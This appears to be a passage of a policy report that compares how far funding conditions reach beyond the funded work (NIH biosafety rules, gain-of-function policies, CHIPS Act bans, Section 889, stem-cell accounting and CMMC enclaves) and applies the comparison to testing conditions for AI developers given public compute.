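Human-subjects assurances no longer extend to studies without federal support, but a biosafety rule from the same department still covers privately funded work. If a university takes any money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for genetic engineering, it must apply NIH's safety rules to all its genetic engineering, including projects that a company or charity pays for. The requirement doesn't extend to other kinds of research. A testing condition could likewise cover, for example, all of a developer's biology models but none of its translation software.

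### The NIH Guidelines

The rule dates from the 1970s. The current NIH Guidelines (2024) cover work with recombinant DNA or RNA (molecules that scientists make by joining pieces together and that can replicate in a living cell), synthetic DNA or RNA, and any cell, organism or virus containing them.

The applicability clause covers all such research "conducted at or sponsored by" an institution that receives any NIH support for it. The same wording caused trouble in the National Research Act of 1974, which did not specify whose funding brought research under the rules. NIH resolved the ambiguity by adding that institutions must comply "irrespective of the source of funding".

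Suppose one laboratory has an NIH grant to put a gene into yeast, and another laboratory at the same university uses a charity's money to alter an influenza virus. Because of the yeast grant, the influenza work must also follow the Guidelines. The clause sets no minimum grant size, and an "institution" can be a private company. A biotech startup with one small NIH award for gene research therefore has the same duty as a university.

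If the influenza team broke the rules, the team would have no NIH grant to cut. NIH could instead suspend, limit or end its funding for other recombinant research at the university, or require prior approval for any or all of the university's recombinant projects. Colleagues who had done nothing wrong could lose their grants, so the university has a strong reason to monitor privately funded laboratories. The clause covers only funding for recombinant research, so NIH could not use it to cut funding for a sleep study, for example.

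The NIH Guidelines apply to research that uses a particular technique, which is only a rough guide to danger. They don't cover a team that grows a deadly natural virus without altering its genes, regardless of who funds the work, but they may cover a team that moves a gene between harmless bacteria. NIH handles the harmless cases by matching the requirements to the risk. It exempts some experiments. For others, researchers must notify the institutional biosafety committee, a local review body, when they begin. Riskier experiments need the committee's approval first, and a few also need NIH's.

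The Guidelines also contain something close to a derivative-model clause. When materials developed with NIH money are used in human trials, the Guidelines apply if the institution that developed the materials sponsors or takes part in the trial. A collaboration or contract counts as taking part, but only supplying the materials does not. A similar term for AI would let testers examine a model used in a joint project with another company, but not a copy run by a stranger who had downloaded the weights.

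NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* requires contractors on NIH grants to have their own biosafety committees. The testing paragraph in Biden's order on federal sites did not extend its requirements to contractors in this way. The institution-wide biosafety rule applies only in the US. Abroad, the Guidelines cover only research that NIH funds and human trials of the kind just described.

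### Two policies on dual-use research

Dual-use research is work with a legitimate purpose that someone could misuse to cause harm, such as an experiment showing how to make a virus spread more easily. The 2014 US policy on this research applied to institutions that received federal money for life sciences research and worked with any of 15 listed agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. It therefore covered some privately funded projects that had no federal support.

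The 2024 policy mainly covered research that federal agencies funded or sponsored. It dealt separately with privately funded work at institutions that received federal money, and it did not cover organisations with no federal funding. According to COGR, an association of research institutions, the policy vastly increased the number of agents, toxins and kinds of experiment that needed review. It was to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered its replacement the day before.

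### Enforcement terms in the May 2025 order

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means experiments that make a disease agent or toxin more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist a vaccine, and that could have significant consequences for society. The order required agencies to include four terms in every life sciences contract or grant.

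Under the first term, the recipient agrees that its compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover roughly three times its losses from a recipient that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A university that hid a violation could owe far more than the grant was worth.

The recipient must also certify that it does not "operate, participate in, or fund" dangerous research that breaks the order or the policies made under it. The text of the certification is not limited to federally funded work, so a recipient could not safely sign it while paying for forbidden experiments with its own money. However, the words "in foreign countries" are ambiguous. They could restrict the whole certification to work abroad, or only the part about other risky life sciences research. Constitutional limits on certifications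 might narrow it further.

The third term lets the government treat a grant recipient's violation as a violation by the recipient's employer or institution, so a university could be held responsible for one professor's breach. A compute programme whose terms bind individual users, such as ACCESS, could adopt a similar term to give universities a reason to supervise those users.

Finally, a recipient or institution that breaks the terms may immediately lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences grants for up to five years. The order doesn't limit the loss of current funding to the project at fault, or even to the life sciences. These penalties are much larger than the one in the NIH Guidelines, although officials can choose whether to impose them.

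### The rules in late 2026

The order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the 2014 and 2024 policies along with two others. It bans federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven dangerous results, if the consequences for society could be serious. If research might produce such a result, an independent body must review the proposal before an agency can fund it.

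The policy is less strict about privately funded research. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions. Once a year, it must tell its main federal funder about any privately funded work that is dangerous or might become so. But the funding ban and the independent review apply only to federally funded research. The government "strongly encourages" institutions to stop dangerous privately funded experiments but doesn't require them to. A university could apparently continue an experiment that no federal agency would fund, as long as it reported the work.

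The policy repeats three of the order's four enforcement terms but leaves the fourth, the certification, off its list of required contract terms. It still keeps the whole order in effect.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a broader policy to replace the Guidelines. The draft would cover natural disease agents, toxins and prions as well as genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms other than plants. An institution with any NIH funding would have to follow it. A hospital whose only NIH grant paid for a sleep study would have to apply the policy to a virus experiment that a drug company sponsored.

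| Rules | What brings an institution in | Duty for its privately funded work |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | NIH support for recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA research | Same biosafety rules as for funded work, within that subject |
| July 2026 policy | Federal funding for life sciences research | Check all life sciences work and report dangerous projects yearly |
| NIH draft, August 2026 | Any NIH funding | Same biosafety rules as for funded work, for all biohazards in biomedical laboratories |

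According to NIH's (2026) comparison of the old and new rules, an official authorized to represent the institution would sign a written assurance, valid for four years once NIH approved it. Five months earlier, another office in the same department had narrowed the human-subjects assurance, so the department appears to have no general policy on how far a funding condition should extend. The case for a broad condition is stronger in biosafety than in human-subjects research, because an escaped virus could infect people who had nothing to do with the experiment.

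Neither change was complete by mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of new research rules, still listed NIH's draft as under consideration and advised institutions to watch for agencies' guidance on the July policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous will remain on hold until the agency sets its own requirements.

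### Evidence on compliance and cost

Outsiders can partly see how institutions apply the Guidelines. Institutions must report significant problems, violations and accidents to NIH within 30 days and, since June 2025, publish their biosafety committees' minutes, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. But these records can't show the compliance rate, because a private project that a laboratory never disclosed to its committee would not appear in them.

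There is also little evidence on how much burden these rules create. COGR warned that the 2024 policy placed "substantial new burdens" on institutions, but the policy's quick withdrawal left little time to measure them. ABSA (2026), the biosafety profession's association, wanted less paperwork for well-understood, low-risk research. It also asked NIH to cover natural disease agents and to develop a single risk-assessment framework for all research, whoever funded it. The people who would run a wider system were therefore willing to accept one, provided that low-risk projects faced fewer requirements. NIH's draft partly meets that condition by letting one or a few committee members approve certain lower-risk work for the whole committee.

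The clearest harm so far comes from the pause on funded research. It has stopped 40 projects since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and that doctors can treat it. Some of the paused work concerned antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. This harm comes from a ban with a vague boundary, and it doesn't show how harmful it is to extend a safety rule to private work.

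The same article quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter oversight, who thought the July policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, saw it as an attempt to chill all infectious disease research. By contrast, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the policy as a single, clear standard.

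### Companies that take no federal money

None of these funding conditions binds a private company that takes no federal money. The July policy encourages such companies to adopt equivalent safeguards and warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for federal money later, but a company that never plans to apply can ignore that warning.

Trump's order gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy for research without federal funding and propose any legislation it needed. The July 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would still take a new statute, and leaves the options to a working group. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, privately funded research is generally outside federal policy, except for work with especially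 dangerous pathogens and toxins listed as "select agents", which existing law already covers.

The government may also reach private laboratories through their suppliers. Harvard Medical School notes that by July 2027, recipients of federal money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. If those suppliers screen every order, they will also check customers without federal grants. A testing condition on public compute doesn't extend to outsiders in this way, because a developer that declines the compute can train its models without dealing with anyone who signed the terms.

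The July policy also has a gap for AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. A startup could therefore train a model to design viruses without violating the policy, and a condition on public compute could cover such models.

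### A testing duty limited to high-risk models

The trigger in the NIH Guidelines would work badly for AI. If it were copied exactly, a developer's other biology models would come under the testing duty only if the developer used public compute for a biology model. A developer could avoid the duty by using the public machines for translation and its own for biology. The trigger in the NIH draft would work better, because any NIH money brings in all of an institution's biohazard research. Under a similar rule for AI, a startup that accepted public compute for any project would have to let testers examine all its high-risk models, wherever it trained them.

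The programme would then have to define "high-risk". Biosafety officials have tried three approaches, each with a rough equivalent for models.

| Basis of the definition | Biosafety example | Possible equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Joined or synthetic DNA in the NIH Guidelines | Models trained on genetic sequences | Misses a general chatbot that is good at biology |
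| List | The 15 agents and toxins in the 2014 policy | Models built for listed tasks, such as designing viruses | Misses new dangers until officials update the list |
| Result | Seven dangerous outcomes in the July 2026 policy | Models that could help a novice make a weapon | Hard to judge before testing |

A definition based on results tracks the danger most closely, but it is especially awkward to apply to AI. A biologist can often foresee a hazard from the organism and the planned change, whereas a developer may not know what a general model can do until after training. Testers might therefore have to examine a model before they knew whether they had the right to do so. A programme could avoid this by defining the class with facts known in advance, such as the training data and intended use, and adding any model that later showed a dangerous ability.

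Under the July policy, researchers must stop an experiment at once if it unexpectedly becomes dangerous, and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. They can lose funding for failing to recognise the danger as well as for failing to report it. A similar rule would give AI developers less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, though it could also punish a small team for an honest mistake.

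The rules also usefully distinguish what an institution must check from what it must submit for review. A developer could similarly send the programme a confidential list of all its models each year, with a short explanation of why most fall outside the high-risk class. Testers would examine only the high-risk models, but they would also need to check some of the developer's exclusions. Under the July policy, an independent body may each year check up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their proposals are not dangerous. This approach would take far less work than testing every model, but the developer would have to reveal that its private models exist.

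The penalty should extend beyond the class of models the rules cover. If a compute programme copied NIH's limit, a developer that used the public machines only for translation would lose nothing by hiding a dangerous biology model. To deter that, the programme would need a broader penalty, like the institution-wide suspensions at Duke and Johns Hopkins.

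## Chip subsidies and telecoms bans: conditions that follow a company

Biosafety conditions mostly bind universities and hospitals, which can't easily give up federal money. Large companies have more choice, yet several chipmakers have accepted conditions on factories that no American subsidy paid for. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered $39 billion to companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment in the United States. A company that takes the money for one American factory must limit its expansion in China for ten years, even if it pays for that expansion itself. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act similarly bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecoms equipment, even in offices that do no government work.

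### The two CHIPS Act bans

Each CHIPS recipient must sign an agreement with the Commerce Department by the date of its award. Under the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*, the company promises that for ten years from the award it will avoid any "significant transaction" involving "the material expansion of semiconductor manufacturing capacity" in China or another country of concern, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea.

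The Act also forbids the recipient from knowingly doing joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licensing technology to one, if the technology raises national-security concerns. Such an entity could be a company based in China, or a company elsewhere in which the Chinese government holds at least 25%.

Neither ban depends on where the company spends the subsidy. A company could prove that it spent every federal dollar in Ohio and still break the agreement by building a factory in China with its own profits. This makes sense because a subsidy for one factory frees the company's own money for another. Similarly, a developer that trains a translation model on a public supercomputer can use its own chips for other work, so the state has indirectly helped with that work too.

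The Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) defines an expansion as "material" if new physical space, such as a cleanroom (the dust-free area where companies make chips), raises an existing factory's capacity by more than 5%. The rule is looser for older "legacy" chips, such as logic chips of the 28-nanometre generation or earlier. An existing legacy factory can add space if its capacity grows by less than 10%. A company can also build a new legacy factory if at least 85% of the output, by value, ends up in products used in a country of concern.

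A company planning an expansion that might be material must notify the department, even if it thinks an exception applies. The department has 90 days to make an initial decision. If the department ultimately rejects the plan, the company has 45 days to show that it has dropped it. Otherwise it must repay the whole award, unless the department agrees to other measures that reduce the risk.

### Which affiliates count

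The expansion ban binds the company that receives the award, called the "covered entity", and "members of the affiliated group". Congress borrowed the definition of an affiliated group from tax law, which generally requires 80% ownership. That definition normally excludes foreign companies, but Congress removed the exclusion here, so the ban also covers a wholly owned subsidiary in Shanghai.

The department's draft rule set the ownership threshold at 50%, but the department went back to 80% after companies pointed out that 50% didn't match the statute. A joint venture that is 70% owned by the recipient is therefore usually outside the group. The ban still covers the recipient's own transactions with the venture, and the department warned that general legal principles might make the recipient responsible for what the venture does.

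The joint-research ban was harder to handle because the statute mentions only the recipient. The department worried that a parent company could put the award in one subsidiary and do the forbidden research through another. The Act let the department make agreements on whatever terms it considered appropriate, so it added a condition on any "related entity", meaning one that "controls or is controlled by, or is under common control with, the covered entity". This is close to the test for affiliates in California's SB 53.

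| | Expansion ban | Joint-research ban |
|---|---|---|
| Companies whose acts count | Recipient and companies linked by about 80% ownership | Recipient, plus any company under common control |
| Duration | Ten years from the award | Term of the award |
| Repayment | Full award, unless the department accepts other measures | Full award if the recipient breaks the ban; up to the full award if a related company does |

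The condition on related companies covers more of them than the 80% test would, but the department can choose a lighter penalty. A compute agreement could combine penalties in the same way, with a strict one if the recipient hides a model from testers and a flexible one if a sister company does. The flexibility leaves companies unsure what will happen to them. The law firm Crowell & Moring called the technology standard "amorphous" in *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), and advised parent companies to find out whether any of their subsidiaries were taking the money.

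### What companies objected to

An undated draft amendment from Senator Cotton's office would have barred "any transaction" involving an expansion of chipmaking in China. The enacted law covers only significant transactions and material expansions, and left the department to define those terms. The department received 27 comments on its draft rule, mostly about the effects on ordinary business.

One complaint was that the draft counted new equipment as expansion. Chip factories replace machines all the time, and a newer machine often produces a little more. The department agreed to count only added cleanroom space. It noted that this was also much easier to monitor than output, which rises and falls with demand.

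The department also exempted patent licences, work on international technical standards, and research within a corporate group. It dropped a proposal to treat any transaction above $100,000, a tiny sum in this industry, as significant, and left the threshold to be set in each agreement.

The department refused to raise the main thresholds. The chip industry's association, SIA, argued in its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) that Congress had expressly exempted existing legacy factories, so recipients that owned them needed more flexibility. Some companies wanted to expand those factories by 15 or 25%. The department kept the limit at 10% because companies could otherwise avoid the ban on new factories by greatly enlarging old ones. Companies also said they often didn't know where their chips ended up after several resales, which made the 85% test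 hard to apply. The department told them to develop ways to track this.

Even after all this scrutiny, the final rule defined material expansion as growth at "an existing facility", which seemed to leave out entirely new factories. The Department of Commerce corrected the definition three months later. A ban on a few named acts depends heavily on how the drafter defines them, so it helps to test the definitions on the most obvious case first.

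### What the chipmakers' acceptance shows

Intel signed its agreement in November 2024 for an award of about $7.9 billion. Around the same time, the department finalised awards of up to $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.2 billion for Micron and $4.7 billion for Samsung. TSMC and Samsung already had factories in China, so the expansion ban limited something they might have wanted to do.

The bans also survived a renegotiation. In August 2025 the government agreed to take shares in Intel and pay out the remaining $5.7 billion early. Intel announced that the "claw-back" provisions on its earlier grants would be removed. But Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed a week later, shows that the limits on foreign expansion and joint research remained, and that a breach could still mean repaying some or all of the money. The government gave up much of its control over the funded projects, including construction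 milestones, a share of the profits and most workforce requirements, but kept the conditions on the rest of the company. The expansion ban was still in the federal code in mid-2026, according to the eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*.

So large companies will accept company-wide conditions for enough money, but it is harder to say how much is enough. The department expected the rule to affect fewer than ten firms, since few potential recipients had factories in countries of concern. Companies without factories there gave up little by signing, and those with them could keep them running. The department deliberately left what companies would lose by not expanding in China out of its cost analysis, reasoning that applicants could weigh that themselves. We also can't tell from the list of recipients which companies never applied because of the bans.

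The money clearly mattered. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* reports that some companies delayed their projects before the final awards and blamed uncertainty about federal funding. Intel's award was roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times the rental value of the largest allocation in the British open call for compute, so a startup offered a few million dollars' worth of compute might refuse conditions that Intel accepted. But Intel's award was only about 7% of its $108 billion in capital investment over five years, and public compute can be a much larger share of a startup's budget.

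### Section 889: buying equipment and using it

Section 889 has two parts, both covering telecoms and video equipment from five Chinese companies (Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua) and their affiliates. Part A, in force since August 2019, stops federal agencies from buying the equipment or anything that relies on it as an essential component. Part B, in force since August 2020, stops agencies from contracting with a company that uses the equipment.

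Suppose a firm sells accounting services to the government and has Huawei routers in its warehouse. Under Part A it can keep the routers, because it isn't selling them. Under Part B it loses the contract unless an exception or waiver applies. *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (DoD, GSA, and NASA 2020), the interim rule for Part B, applies the ban "regardless of whether that use is in performance of work under a Federal contract". Part A resembles a model-level testing condition, since it covers only what the government receives, while Part B is closer to a developer-level one.

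| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| What an agency may not do | Buy the equipment | Contract with a company that uses it |
| Private use by the contractor | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Subcontractors | Bound by the same ban | Not bound |
| What a bidder must declare | Whether it will supply the equipment | Whether it uses the equipment anywhere |
| Likely way to avoid it | Keep the equipment in private business | Sign the contract through a separate company |

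Part B is much more work for a contractor. To comply with Part A, a company needs to know what is in the products it sells to the government. For Part B, it also has to consider its own phones, cameras and internet service. The three agencies even asked for comments on equipment that belongs to a contractor's landlord.

To keep the search manageable, the rules require only a "reasonable inquiry". A company must look at the information it already has about who made its equipment, but it doesn't need an audit. If it finds no banned equipment, it can declare that it uses none. An inaccurate declaration is a breach of contract.

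The agencies estimated that Part B's ban on five suppliers would cost businesses at least $12 billion in its first year, and the government another $11 billion. About $11 billion of the cost to business came from assuming that contractors would make a new declaration with every offer, or nearly 39 million declarations a year at three hours each. With the other assumptions unchanged, one declaration a year from each of the 387,967 registered vendors would cost about $110 million. The agencies were already planning to allow annual declarations, as they had for Part A four months after it took effect.

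The estimate also left out what companies would spend searching for the equipment or replacing it, which could be the largest costs, because the agencies had no reliable data on them. The total is therefore a poor measure of the real burden of a company-wide ban. It is still some evidence that the yearly list of models suggested earlier would be less work than a new declaration with each application for machine time.

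### Waivers and ways around Part B

The head of an agency could waive Part B once for a contractor, until August 2022 at the latest. The contractor had to list where the equipment was in its supply chain and submit a plan for removing it. The agency then had to consult the office of the director of national intelligence and notify Congress. This would take at least a few weeks, and an agency in a hurry could choose another bidder. The director could also grant waivers with no fixed end date.

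A temporary waiver of this kind would suit a developer that already had several untested models when it won public compute. The developer could list these models and agree on a date for testing each one. The CHIPS agreements are more generous, as they record a company's existing factories and research partnerships and let them continue.

Part B was easier to avoid than the CHIPS bans. Under the 2020 rule, it bound only the company that signed the contract. A corporate group could set up a subsidiary without Chinese equipment for federal work and keep using the equipment at the parent company, provided the subsidiary didn't rely on the parent's network. The agencies were considering whether to extend the ban to a contractor's parents, subsidiaries and affiliates in the United States. A company could also avoid Part B by working as a subcontractor, since it didn't apply to subcontractors.

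Some companies could more simply stop selling to the government. Before Part B took effect, the agencies expected this, especially from innovative technology firms and in markets where the government was a small customer. They thought it would raise prices and leave some agencies without a supplier. This forecast doesn't show how many firms actually left. But the firms they worried about have a lot in common with the leading AI developers, which can do without public compute.

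### A short list of forbidden acts

The CHIPS Act and Part B apply to a whole company without requiring officials to inspect everything it does. The company promises not to do a few specific things, and the government investigates if it suspects a breach. The Commerce Department expected at most ten notifications a year under the expansion ban, which would cost it about $110,000 to review. Testing every model a large developer makes would surely cost far more.

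The CHIPS ban is easy to enforce partly because a chip factory is hard to hide. It takes years to build and needs expensive machines, and the trade press reports on it. Part B relies on companies to report on themselves because nobody outside can easily spot a router in a back office. Releasing an AI model to the public is as visible as building a factory, so a compute agreement could forbid the recipient to release any model for designing viruses without first offering it to testers. A ban on secretly training such a model would be more like the router ban, because the programme would have to trust the developer's declaration or rely on an employee to report a false one.

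Like the biosafety lists, a list of forbidden acts misses dangers that nobody has named yet. Congress already knew which five suppliers it distrusted, but testers often examine a model because they don't yet know what it can do. Testers could examine the models that a recipient made with public compute, while a few bans covered everything else the recipient did.

The penalty would need adjusting, because a chipmaker can pay back a grant but a developer can't return GPU hours. The agreement would have to set a price for those hours at the start. At the rental prices used earlier, a startup with an allocation the size of Cosine's would owe at most $1.5 million. That might ruin a small firm, but a well-funded one could choose to pay it to keep a model secret.

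## Stem cells and defence data: how recipients separate funded from unfunded work

A chipmaker can't escape the CHIPS Act bans by paying for a Chinese factory itself. By contrast, from 2001 to 2009, when the federal government would fund research on only certain embryonic stem cells, US universities could study others with private money, even in the same building, if they kept the costs separate. Similarly, under the Defense Department's cybersecurity rules, a contractor that confines protected military data to one part of its network doesn't need to have the rest assessed. In both cases, officials expected recipients to split their work and told them how.

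### The 2001 stem-cell rule

Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body. Scientists usually obtain them from a human embryo a few days old, and removing them destroys the embryo. The cells can multiply in a laboratory for years. Scientists call the descendants of one embryo's cells a "line", and a single line can supply many laboratories.

In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. The cut-off date kept federal grants from rewarding anyone for destroying another embryo. Federal law still allowed research on newer lines with non-federal money. The policy covered 78 lines, of which only about 20 were usable, according to California Healthline's *Federal Funding Rules Complicate Stem Cell Research*.

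The limit applied to indirect support as well as grants. In an article that COGR shared with its member universities, Robert Kenney explained how to keep federal money away from the other lines. The problem was growing because new funding, such as California's Proposition 71, was bringing more non-federal stem-cell work into universities that also had federal grants.

California Healthline reported that violating the restriction could bring civil or criminal penalties, or put a laboratory's or a whole university's federal funding at risk. Universities got nearly two thirds of their research budgets from the federal government. A violation in the one restricted activity could therefore affect the entire institution, which helps to explain why some universities were so cautious.

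### Separate rooms, equipment and accounts

NIH relied on accounting to separate eligible from ineligible stem-cell work. It told universities that following the approved methods for allocating costs would keep ineligible stem-cell costs off federal programmes. The University of Washington applied this approach to buildings, equipment, staff, supplies and purchased services. Before starting, a lead researcher needed confirmation from their school or college that the proposal met the guidelines.

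Some costs were easy to separate, such as the cost of a dish of cells bought with a donor's money, but shared costs were harder. Universities add a percentage to federal grants to pay for things like electricity and administration. If a building cost $1 million a year to run and ineligible stem-cell work took up 5% of it, the university would have to remove about $50,000 from the total before working out the government's share. According to Inside Higher Ed, the University of Minnesota did this even for the cost of lighting.

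Harvard used a separate system for equipment. It asked its stem-cell researchers which machines they might use in the next five years, then labelled equipment red, yellow or green according to whether it had federal funding and spare capacity. A COGR meeting record shows that most of the equipment passed this check, and the university moved some of the rest into small service centres. At the Joslin Diabetes Center, a Harvard affiliate, researchers had to do their stem-cell work in a room renovated with non-federal money. The Harvard Crimson's *Stem Cells To Get Federal Funding* describes researchers buying second sets of expensive equipment and supplies.

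Staff time had to be separated too. If an NIH grant paid a technician's whole salary, the technician couldn't spend an afternoon on an ineligible line unless the university moved that part of the salary to another account. UC Davis' *Stem Cell Financial Guidelines* made lead researchers primarily responsible for all this and required them to make sure everyone on their teams knew the restrictions.

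The burden of separating funded from unfunded work varied among universities. The University of Minnesota told Inside Higher Ed that it had duplicated little equipment, and noted that many of its stem-cell researchers were new to the university. New arrivals could presumably equip their laboratories with private money from the start, whereas an established group had to sort out years of mixed purchases. Separation would also be easiest for a compute recipient before its first public project, when it had few datasets and models to trace.

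None of these accounts gives a total cost. Some researchers complained of a "cumbersome dual system" that put Americans at a disadvantage, but they had an interest in ending the restrictions. They also didn't separate the burden of duplication from the effect of having so few usable lines, and a laboratory might have lost more time to poor cells than to paperwork.

President Obama removed many of the limits in March 2009, and NIH then wrote new guidelines, according to Stanford Law School's *Are We There Yet?* (2012). The University of Michigan's *Guidance for Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells Ineligible for Federal Funding* still requires non-federal money for taking cells from embryos and for work on any cell line not in NIH's registry. To keep this work separate, researchers must tag the equipment used for it, and the university must leave the laboratory space out of its overhead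 calculations.

### Sherley v. Sebelius

Obama's policy led to a lawsuit over the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, an older restriction that Congress has regularly added to spending laws since 1996. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012), the amendment bars NIH from funding the creation of human embryos for research or "research in which" embryos "are destroyed". NIH clearly couldn't pay a laboratory to take cells from an embryo, but the question was whether it could pay a second laboratory to experiment on those cells afterwards.

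Two scientists sued to stop the funding. They argued that all research on embryonic stem cells depends on destroying embryos, so the amendment covered the later experiments too. A district court thought they would probably win and temporarily blocked the funding in 2010.

The appeals court overturned that order the next year. Judge Ginsburg (2011), writing for the majority, found the amendment ambiguous because "research" could mean one project or a long process that began with the embryo. The majority thought it was reasonable for NIH to read the word as one project. The present tense of "are destroyed" supported NIH's reading, because the embryo was already gone when the funded project began. Congress had also kept renewing the amendment while NIH was paying for work on the cells. Judge Henderson dissented, treating the extraction of the cells and the later experiments as parts of the same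 research.

In 2012, the appeals court upheld a final judgment for the government. Chief Judge Sentelle followed the court's earlier conclusion that a project using existing cells does not destroy embryos, according to Religion Clause's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Obama Administration Embryonic Stem Cell Research Guidelines* (2012). He also rejected the argument that the funded research unlawfully put embryos at risk.

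Congress's funding ban therefore applied to the step in which someone destroyed an embryo, but not to later projects that used the cells. Bush's rule had instead restricted cells according to their origin. If a private clinic created a new line in 2003, that line remained ineligible in every laboratory that later received it, no matter how many times the cells had divided.

A compute agreement could take either approach. If it covered only "training on public machines", it might miss a student model that the developer later distilled privately. A derivative-model clause would work more like Bush's rule, because it would follow the model's descendants. Laboratories can check NIH's registry to see whether a line is eligible. A compute programme could similarly keep a register of supported models and require developers to add the models they build from them.

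*Sherley* doesn't settle how a court would interpret such an agreement. According to Justia's *Sherley, et al. v. Sebelius, et al* (2012), the judges used the *Chevron* test, which meant accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2024. A compute agreement is also a contract, and courts sometimes interpret an unclear contract term against the side that wrote it, which here would usually be the government.

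### Defence contractors and their enclaves

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's system for checking that contractors protect sensitive information. The Federal Register rule *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) requires certain contractors to reach a particular security level to win a contract. The department planned to introduce the requirements in four phases over three years.

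Much of the system concerns controlled unclassified information (CUI), which isn't secret but needs protection under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Technical drawings of a military part could qualify. A company that handles CUI generally needs Level 2, which has 110 security requirements. Applying all of them to every computer in a large company would be expensive, so many contractors create an enclave, a closed-off part of the network where they keep all their CUI. Secureframe's *What is a CUI enclave?* quotes the programme's accreditation body, which defines an enclave as system resources that share a "single, common, and continuous security perimeter".

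Suppose a manufacturer has 500 employees, 40 of whom design parts for the Navy. The company could give those 40 separate accounts and servers that the other 460 cannot access. If the separation works, an assessor can skip the company's commercial systems.

The Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Scope* sets out the official rules, which divide a contractor's equipment into categories. The table puts them in simpler terms.

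| Equipment | Treatment at Level 2 |
|---|---|
| Stores, processes or transmits CUI | Fully assessed |
| Protects those systems, such as a firewall | Assessed on the security functions it provides |
| Could handle CUI, but company policy says it shouldn't | In scope; the company documents how it manages the risk, and the assessor may make limited checks |
| Specialised equipment, such as factory machinery | Documented in the security plan, but not assessed against the other requirements |
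| Separated from CUI systems, unable to handle CUI and not protecting them | Not assessed |

A contractor can't take a computer out of scope just by promising to keep CUI off it. TrustedSec's *CMMC Scope* explains that a machine is in scope if it can handle CUI, even if nobody intends it to, or if it isn't properly separated from machines that handle CUI. The contractor must also be ready to explain why an excluded machine can't handle the data, according to the University of Hawaii's *Level 2*. An employee's ordinary laptop can stay out of scope if it only displays a virtual desktop running inside the enclave.

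This default would help a compute programme. The agreement could treat each of the developer's new models as covered until the developer showed that the model had used no public machine time and none of the weights or outputs of a supported model. Coverage would still be decided model by model, but the developer would have to keep records to prove that a model was exempt.

Some organisations can't easily build an enclave. *Organized CMMC RFI Responses* (Waldron, 2026) collects replies from members of a contractors' association to a government request for comments. One respondent in commercial healthcare said that CUI and ordinary patient records could sit in the same active systems, and that duplicating the medical and computing equipment would slow those systems down and could endanger patients. A developer that trains and serves all its models on one shared platform might have a similar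 problem, although a delay in training would rarely threaten anyone's safety.

### The 2026 pause

Phase 1 of CMMC, which relies on contractors to assess themselves, began in November 2025. Phase 2 was due to introduce certification by outside assessors on 10 November 2026, but the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) suspended it in July. According to the department's *About CMMC*, Level 2 contractors must still assess themselves every three years and confirm their compliance annually. The government also carries out some assessments. Contractors are still bound by contract to protect the information, so they still have a reason to build enclaves.

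Cost was one of the main reasons for the pause. The Small Business Administration estimated that outside certification would cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). That is roughly ten times the highest value of a maximum award on the UK's Rapid Access route for small firms, so a startup would have no good reason to accept the free compute if it had to pay for an audit on this scale. The programme could instead rely on the public machine's usage records and check the developer's private records only occasionally.

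There may also have been too few assessors. The government's audit office, GAO, found that the department had not assessed and documented how it would deal with a shortage. Waivers could help individual companies, but too many would undermine the programme's purpose of verifying compliance.

The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause and some degree of reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). The assessors asked how the government would now prove that contractors were following the rules. The question is reasonable, even though assessors earn money from certification, and Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, acknowledged that the department still had to resolve it.

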